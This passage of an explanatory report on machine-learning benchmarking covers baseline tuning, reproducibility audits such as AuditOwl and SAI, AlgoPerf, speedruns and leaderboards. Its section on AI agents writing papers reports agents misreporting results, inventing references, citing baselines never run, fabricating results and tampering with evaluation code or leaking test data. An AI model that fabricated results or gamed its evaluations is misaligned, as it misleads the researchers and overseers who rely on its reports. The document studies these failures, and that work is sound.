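These rates overstate the problem, because a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one test, and many pairs are near-ties that nobody would present as a clear win. The averaging method also matters. One of the ten leaderboards averages raw errors across 13 regression tasks, so a task with large units can dominate the average. If a single task supplied the whole lead, the ratio in the second test would be 1/√13 ≈ 0.28. The average ratio over the 190 pairs was 0.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, which strongly suggests that one task decided almost every comparison.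 Dividing each task's error by that of a simple baseline before averaging, as some forecasting papers do, would avoid this.

Oh asks reviewers to check whether a claim's wording fits the reported statistics, which takes no new experiments. Oh also asks them to think twice before requesting more baselines, because such requests push authors to chase leaderboard positions. That caution is reasonable when the request is just for "more", but a reviewer who can name the missing method should still ask for it, since one tuned nearest-neighbour baseline would have changed several of the recommender papers.

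### Papers with no test in common

The steps above assume that the old and new methods appear in one table, which is often not the case in research on pruning (removing weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster). *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers and found that the field lacked standard benchmarks and metrics, so it was hard to tell which methods were better or how much progress the field had made.

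Pruning results are especially hard to compare because they involve a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. Suppose one paper removes 60% of a network's weights and loses 0.5 points of accuracy, while another cuts a different network's operations by 40% and loses 0.3 points. A reader can't rank the two methods, because the networks differ and removing weights doesn't reduce operations in proportion. Even on the same network, one method may be better for light pruning and the other for heavy pruning.

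Methods from two papers can be compared indirectly if both papers include the same control. A common control in pruning is to remove the weights closest to zero. Suppose method A beats this control by 1.0 point and method B beats it by 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.3. The estimated gap between A and B is 0.4 points, with a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. The gap is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't good evidence that A is better. The estimate also assumes that both teams ran the control equally well and on similar tasks. If A's team ran it badly, the estimate will favor A.

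Without a shared control, the ranking is unknown until someone runs both methods on the same network at several levels of pruning. The confusion continued after the 2020 review. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) mentions fairness and the comparison setup in its subtitle.

### What a failed check shows

A result is reproducible, in the narrow sense, if rerunning the original code on the original data gives the published numbers. It is replicable if a new experiment, perhaps with new code or other data, supports the same conclusion. Researchers don't use the two words consistently, but the difference is important here because a table with an untuned baseline can be reproducible even if its conclusion is wrong.

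Reports of failed checks also tend to mix up three outcomes:

| Outcome | What it establishes | What the authors might fairly reply |
|---|---|---|
| Failed execution: files are missing, or the code won't run | Outsiders can't check the number this way | The result is right, and the problem is an outdated library or a lost file |
| Failed reproduction: the code runs but gives another number | This run and the paper disagree | The checker used other settings, hardware or seeds |
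| False claim: a fair test contradicts the conclusion | The conclusion is wrong, at least under the tested conditions | The test was too small, or it tested a different claim |

Only the last outcome refutes a paper. Fraud is a further accusation that none of the three establishes without evidence of intent.

### What AuditOwl found in NeurIPS papers

Several groups used AI agents in 2026 to carry out such checks on a larger scale than volunteer reviewers could manage. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, a program in which a language model compares a paper with its code and a second pass tries to refute each problem found. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* gives their results for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025, of which 87 had retrievable code. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per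 paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did.

For just 8% of papers, AuditOwl located the code behind every result it traced. The results in the other 92% could still be correct. If a paper has 20 results and the authors have a 90% chance of including the code for each, all 20 will be covered only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. The 8% figure also measures only whether the code exists, not whether it produces the published numbers.

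Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They considered 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial, which is good for an automated reviewer. But these rates measure false alarms among reported discrepancies, not how often AuditOwl overlooks code that is present. Any such misses would make the 8% too low.

### SAI and the ICML oral papers

SAI, a research-review company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, went further and reran experiments. It examined the 168 papers (about 0.7% of submissions) selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another leading conference. For each paper, its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran what it could, and compared the output with each claim.

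Press accounts agree that more than 40% of claims were reproduced for 34 papers and more than 80% for eight, but they differ on the total number of papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 105 completed reproductions, although it counts only 104 papers with public code. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same results out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Eight papers are 7.6% of 105, 8.7% of 92 and 4.8% of all 168 papers.

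The choice between 92 and 105 makes little difference. How SAI counts unfinished experiments matters far more. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims. When it left out experiments that didn't run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. A good part of the apparent failure therefore came from experiments that SAI didn't complete. 程 nevertheless describes 58 papers (92 minus 34) as impossible to reproduce, though some of them may have had a third of their claims confirmed. The article does add that failing to reproduce a result is very different from fraud.

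Two of SAI's examples can be checked without a training run. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper reported a table of scores from a judge model, but that model appears nowhere in the paper's code, and no script there could produce the table. The first paper's claim looks false, unless the authors released the wrong file. Outsiders can't check the second paper's table, though it may still be correct. Four other papers depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, however careful the authors were.

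SAI has a commercial interest in showing that papers need checking, but its cost estimates help explain why so few people check them. At public cloud prices, the median cost of fully rerunning an oral paper would be about $8,900. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and would be nearly $2.2 million for one. Few readers can spend that much, so it is more practical to find the one experiment the claim depends on.

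### When the checkers disagree

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised a looser exercise on the same conference. Participants used their own coding agents to try to reproduce papers and published logbooks, which an automated judge assessed. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

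Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one failed reproduction is weak evidence against an author. Many of the attempts must also have been small. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 eligible participants $20 each in computing credit, compared with the $8,900 that SAI estimated for a typical oral paper. Authors can reasonably object if someone calls a claim about a large model false after testing it on a much smaller one.

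*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process that lets authors respond before anyone reaches a verdict. They first fill in a checklist stating which results their code should reproduce, under what conditions, and where the computation starts. An agent then inspects the code, runs it where feasible, and drafts requests for clarification or repair. A human reviewer must approve each request before it goes to the authors, and the agent checks the revised code after they respond. In one example, the script ran without trouble but its output didn't match the paper, a failed reproduction that the authors could then explain or correct. Authors can still declare only their safest results, so a reviewer has to compare the checklist with the claims in the abstract.

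Automated checks of a paper's text have larger error rates. 程 describes a 2025 system using GPT-5 that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, with an average of 4.7 per paper. About 83% of its flags were correct, and it missed roughly 40% of real errors. At those rates, an average paper would have about 3.9 real errors among its 4.7 flags, and perhaps 6.5 real errors in total. More than half of the flagged errors concerned mathematics and formulas, so the 99.2% figure is weak evidence of whether the papers' comparisons were fair.

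### Comparisons made by AI agents

AI agents also write papers, and their comparisons need the same checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three coding agents 13 computer-science topics and let each produce three papers per topic, from the idea to the finished manuscript. Two of the researchers then compared each of the 117 papers with its code and logs. Newer models have come out since, so the rates are probably out of date:

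| Problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or settings differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few datasets, model sizes or seeds | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or the paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines that it had never run. Codex rarely misreported anything, but it often called its papers pilot studies and ran too few experiments to support a broad claim. All three agents tended to compare with older baselines even when their own related-work sections discussed newer ones. When Codex repeated its eight GPU topics on faster processors, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

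These faults were hard to see in the manuscripts. An automated reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. When agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

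The text-only reviewer was also unreliable on human papers. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while the human reviewers' gap was 1.52. That contrast is partly circular, because the human scores helped decide which papers were accepted. But the text-only reviewer still barely separated the two groups, so its scores are weak evidence that agents write at a human level.

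The evidence needed for a check is often missing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by automated research agents and found that 92 lacked the material for a reliable check, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agents' papers, cites earlier work in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cites evidence that agents tamper with evaluation code or leak test data when they can. Anyone checking an agent's comparison should therefore rescore its saved outputs with a clean copy of the evaluation code.

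Checking during the research can also help. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents work on two questions from unpublished papers, then read the agents' raw outputs and code. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check the others, caught all five before the final draft. Seven of 11 people asked had expected the agents to cherry-pick, but the agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results and supplied one script to reproduce everything. The researchers behind the unpublished papers still rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress.

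## Shared competitions and maintained leaderboards

Most of the remedies so far rely on authors treating rival methods fairly, or on readers finding out whether they did. Another approach is to have each method's supporters tune it and someone else score the results.

### A common task with hidden answers

The best-known arrangement of this kind, the common task framework, dates from the 1980s. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted it for speech recognition and translation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) lists its three elements: public training data, enrolled competitors and a scoring referee. The referee keeps the test answers hidden, takes each team's predictions or program, and scores every entry with the same code.

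Each team in a shared competition wants its own method to do well, so nobody has to rely on a method's inventor to tune its rivals. Fashionable methods can do poorly in these contests. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, in which the leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical ones.

Even when the test answers are hidden, each score returned to a team reveals a little about them. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a team submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each set scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of the 100 should score about 54%. On new questions, it would score about 50%. Organizers can reduce this problem by limiting the number of submissions, or by showing scores on one part of the hidden data and using another part for the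 final ranking.

A contest like this can establish a record, but the winner may have won only because it used more computing power or a larger network. Comparing methods at equal effort also requires rules about tuning.

### The rules of AlgoPerf

The industry consortium MLCommons runs AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers. An entrant supplies code that updates the weights, sets up the optimizer, selects the training examples and chooses a batch size for each task. The organizers fix everything else, including the network, the data and a target score, and measure how long training takes to reach the target. According to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, the organizers computed every result of the first competition themselves, on identical machines.

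That competition had eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe two sets of tuning rules. Under the external-tuning rules, scoring went as follows:

1. The entrant provided one hyperparameter search space for all the tasks, or a list of five settings.
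2. The organizers trained with five settings on each task and kept the fastest time to the target.
3. They repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median.

Under the self-tuning rules, an entry got a single run, with no separate search. It could adjust its settings during the run, but the time this took counted. These entries had three times as long to reach the target.

To combine the tasks, AlgoPerf divides an entry's time on each one by the fastest entry's time. If this ratio is *r*, the task contributes

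(4 − *r*)/3

to the entry's score when *r* is at most 4, and nothing otherwise. The final score is the average over tasks, so an entry that was fastest on all of them would score 1. Missing a target costs as much as being four times slower than the winner, which makes reliability very valuable.

After the entries were final, the organizers also altered some of the tasks, for instance by changing an activation function. An entry that failed on an altered task lost its score on the original one, a rule meant to catch methods fitted to the benchmark. Dropping the rule afterwards would have changed the ranking of only two entries, although entrants may have behaved differently because they knew it would apply. Because the altered tasks took so much work, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended replacing them with one or two new tasks.

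Even with these rules, a fair comparison required a lot of engineering. Entrants could use either JAX or PyTorch, and the two libraries had different defaults for setting the initial weights and computing a common activation function. Before the organizers adopted newer PyTorch features, the same task could run up to 60% slower in one library than in the other.

### The 2025 results

Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, won under external tuning with a score of 0.78. The organizers' baseline, which used NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, scored 0.57. Distributed Shampoo was about 28% faster than the baseline on average, but it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

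The 28% speedup is less certain than the ranking. To compute it, Kasimbeg and colleagues treated entries that missed a target as if they had reached it just as time ran out. This favors unreliable methods, and one entry with valid scores on only four tasks came third in average speedup. By the same measure, Distributed Shampoo was only 2% faster than the runner-up.

Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual learning-rate schedule with an average of past weights, was the only self-tuning entry to beat the self-tuning baseline, and it was about 8% faster. On the seven tasks that both could train, it was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, which was tuned over five settings.

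No entry reached every target, and only one reliably trained the ResNet-50 image classifier to its target in time. The competition took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, which few developers of a new optimizer could afford. Entrants also knew the target scores and time limits in advance, whereas someone with a new problem has to guess how long to train.

### The standing in 2026

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, published new self-tuning results in October, with newer hardware, tighter time limits and a ninth task, language modelling. They did not rerun the external-tuning contest, so Distributed Shampoo's win there still stands from 2025. These are seven of the 13 new entries:

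| Entry | Score | Rank | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix with a very long warm-up | 0.519 | 2 | 7 |
| NAdamW, the 2025 baseline | 0.451 | 4 | 8 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 0.441 | 5 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 6 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 10 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix with a shorter warm-up | 0.246 | 12 | 2 |

The runner-up was entered as AdEMAMix, but Kasimbeg and colleagues describe it as a very well-tuned AdamW. Its extra running average phases in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average never had much effect. Another AdEMAMix entry, with a shorter warm-up that let the average take effect, came twelfth. A reader who saw only the names and scores could easily credit the extra average for the second-place result.

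Muon's two entries show how much a score depends on settings. Their scores differ by 0.139, and the PyTorch entry's better hyperparameters account for 0.109 of that. Most of the rest came from dividing Muon's extra computation among the processors instead of repeating it on each one.

The ranking also depends on how much tuning the rules allow. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW on all nine tasks and measured speed relative to the time limit, partly by extrapolating unfinished runs. With the best setting for each task, Muon was faster, averaging 1.97 against NAdamW's 1.51. With one setting for all nine, NAdamW was slightly ahead, at 0.99 against 0.93. Someone training a single large model can tune the optimizer for that model, so Muon's sixth place is a poor reason to avoid it there.

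Changing the targets also changes the order of the table, as the last column shows. But the effect of a 10% change varies by task. NAdamW needed about 75% of its original time to reach the easier language-modelling target, but only 5% to reach the easier target for predicting clicks on advertisements. The easier targets therefore partly favour methods that make fast early progress.

### Speedruns

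In the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, anyone can try to break a public speed record for training a small language model. The task is to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors (Jordan, *modded-nanogpt*). The rules forbid changes to the data but allow changes to the network, the optimizer and the batch size. Because results vary, the average loss across runs has to meet the target.

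Each *modded nanogpt* record comes with its code, and the next entrant starts from that code. The baseline is therefore the best result so far, and anyone who finds a better learning rate for it can claim a record. According to the record list, the second record cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4 by tuning the learning rate and encoding word positions differently. The third introduced the Muon optimizer and cut the time to 24.9 minutes.

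METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 speedrun records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. In June, Wang (2026) reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon in the speedrun, doubts that good-looking results in an optimizer paper show that the optimizer works. "I only trust speedruns," he says, as quoted by varunneal.

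The speedrun makes an untuned baseline hard to exploit, but its record list is a poor measure of what each idea contributed. The best AdamW time on the list is about 31 minutes, according to *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that recombines the speedrun's components to build stronger baselines, but the list doesn't show how fast AdamW would train a more modern network. Comparing that AdamW record with a recent Muon record would credit Muon with years of other improvements to the network and software.

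A separate track of the speedrun reduces this problem by counting training steps and allowing changes only to the optimizer, schedules, initial weights and some hyperparameters. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Better hyperparameters alone had lowered Muon's step count by 2.3%, from 3,325 to 3,250, according to a contributor's post on Backlist. Tuning can therefore produce gains as large as those that now set records.

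With gains this small, luck matters as well. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes testing each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and then running most of the others eight times. The noise in the loss was about 0.0014, and djdumpling treated smaller effects as undetectable. If 0.0014 is the standard deviation between single runs, the formula for the gap needed at the 5% level gives almost the same threshold:

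1.96 × 0.0014 × √(2/8) ≈ 0.0014

A threshold like this handles one comparison at a time. If entrants test 1,000 useless changes at the 5% level, about 25 will look like significant improvements by chance. METR points out that the record list doesn't show how many ideas failed.

Public code can still contain bugs. One AI system found that the compiled program had been ignoring the setting for attention window size, a bug that human entrants had missed for months.

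The model is also tiny, with 124 million weights at the start, and it trains for barely a minute. Developers later used Muon for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but Wen and colleagues found that its lead over tuned AdamW shrank at larger sizes. Most speedrun tricks haven't been tested at those sizes. The leaderboard for nanochat, another small language-model project, tries to screen out tricks that suit only one size. Its rules on Mintlify require an improvement to work across models of different depths.

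### Leaderboards that collect published scores

Running every method takes a lot of computation, so many leaderboards collect scores already published or submitted. Ritzert's graph-learning leaderboard, the source of the finding that 67.1% of papers understate at least one baseline, collects them automatically. A language model screens abstracts for relevant papers, finds the datasets and tables in each, and extracts the scores. Each paper's page shows the paper's results beside the three best scores known and adds two simple baselines if the paper left them out.

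A maintained leaderboard makes it easy to see that a baseline score is too low, and there is some evidence that such leaderboards help. Papers understated baselines less often on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a leaderboard by hand. That benchmark also has newer and better datasets, which may explain the difference.

A leaderboard can't correct the experiments behind its scores. Ritzert's software excludes unusual test settings, but it can still put incompatible results in one ranking. A better leaderboard also doesn't stop people from using flawed datasets. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of graph datasets, 42.4% used a group with known flaws, including leaked test data.

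Leaderboards can also mislead when entrants choose which results to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The paper found that a few companies could test many private variants before making one public, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

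If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was. The site's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and that choosing the variant people like best is a real improvement. They are right that variants differ in quality, so 20 points is an upper bound on luck in this example. New votes after the release would also correct a lucky score over time. But the tuning is still unequal, because a company that tests 27 variants on the site's voters has had more chances than one that tests a single model.

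### What a ranking can support

Even a perfectly run leaderboard can measure less than people think. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers treat benchmarks such as ImageNet as tests of general abilities like "visual understanding", although each one contains particular data chosen for a particular purpose. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to concluding that the model with the best score on one test is the best at seeing. Better baseline tuning can't justify that conclusion.

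The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts many of the criticisms. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues in their defence that methods often rank in the same order on new data even when their scores change. The standard example comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the classifiers that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained well-known networks from scratch on a deliberately different collection of images and found that the networks kept the same order.

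That stable order is good evidence for choosing between network designs by their ImageNet rank, and it weakens the claim that years of competition merely fitted methods to one test set. It doesn't meet Raji and colleagues' objection, because a stable order on image classification is weak evidence about vision in general.

AlgoPerf seems to contradict Hardt, because Kasimbeg and colleagues found that scores changed less than ranks when they relaxed the targets. The size of the gaps between entries probably explains the difference. The ImageNet classifiers span years of progress and often differ by several points, while third and seventh place in AlgoPerf are only 0.06 apart. Close entries can swap places after a small change in the rules. Rankings therefore become less trustworthy as the gaps shrink, and they are least trustworthy at the top of a crowded leaderboard, where authors most want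 to use them.

### A conference track for refutations

A leaderboard can reveal that a paper used a weak baseline, but the paper stays in the record uncorrected. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, want the main conferences to publish peer-reviewed corrections. Two of their examples concern baselines. In the first, a prize-winning 2022 paper claimed that a way of condensing datasets protected privacy, but critics showed that the method did no better than a naive baseline. In the second, a researcher found that the baseline in an optimizer paper was badly tuned, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it.

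Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, important and constructive. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce perfectly but don't support the conclusion, as is usual when a baseline is weak.

One objection to a dedicated track for critiques is that conferences already publish important ones, and have even given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to such papers and sometimes have ties to the criticised work, though they admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope the review criteria would keep out.

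The most serious objection is that refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a case in which critics of a defence against manipulated images later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Critics also have an incentive to find failures, and can undertune the criticised method just as its inventor may have undertuned the baseline. Involving the original authors should help, because they know how to run their method well. Critics should also have to report their tuning budgets.

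No major conference appears to have adopted the full proposal by late 2026. NeurIPS has come closest. It hosted a workshop on *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* in 2018, and for its December 2026 meeting it made an official track of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began at ICLR 2018. *MLRC 2026* welcomes failed reproductions as much as successful ones, as well as studies that test a claim in new settings.

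The new track has a narrower purpose and less standing than Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. A paper must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it is published there rather than in the conference proceedings. A study that retunes a weak baseline could probably qualify, but the call doesn't provide for a link to it from the original paper, so someone who reads only the original may never learn of the correction.
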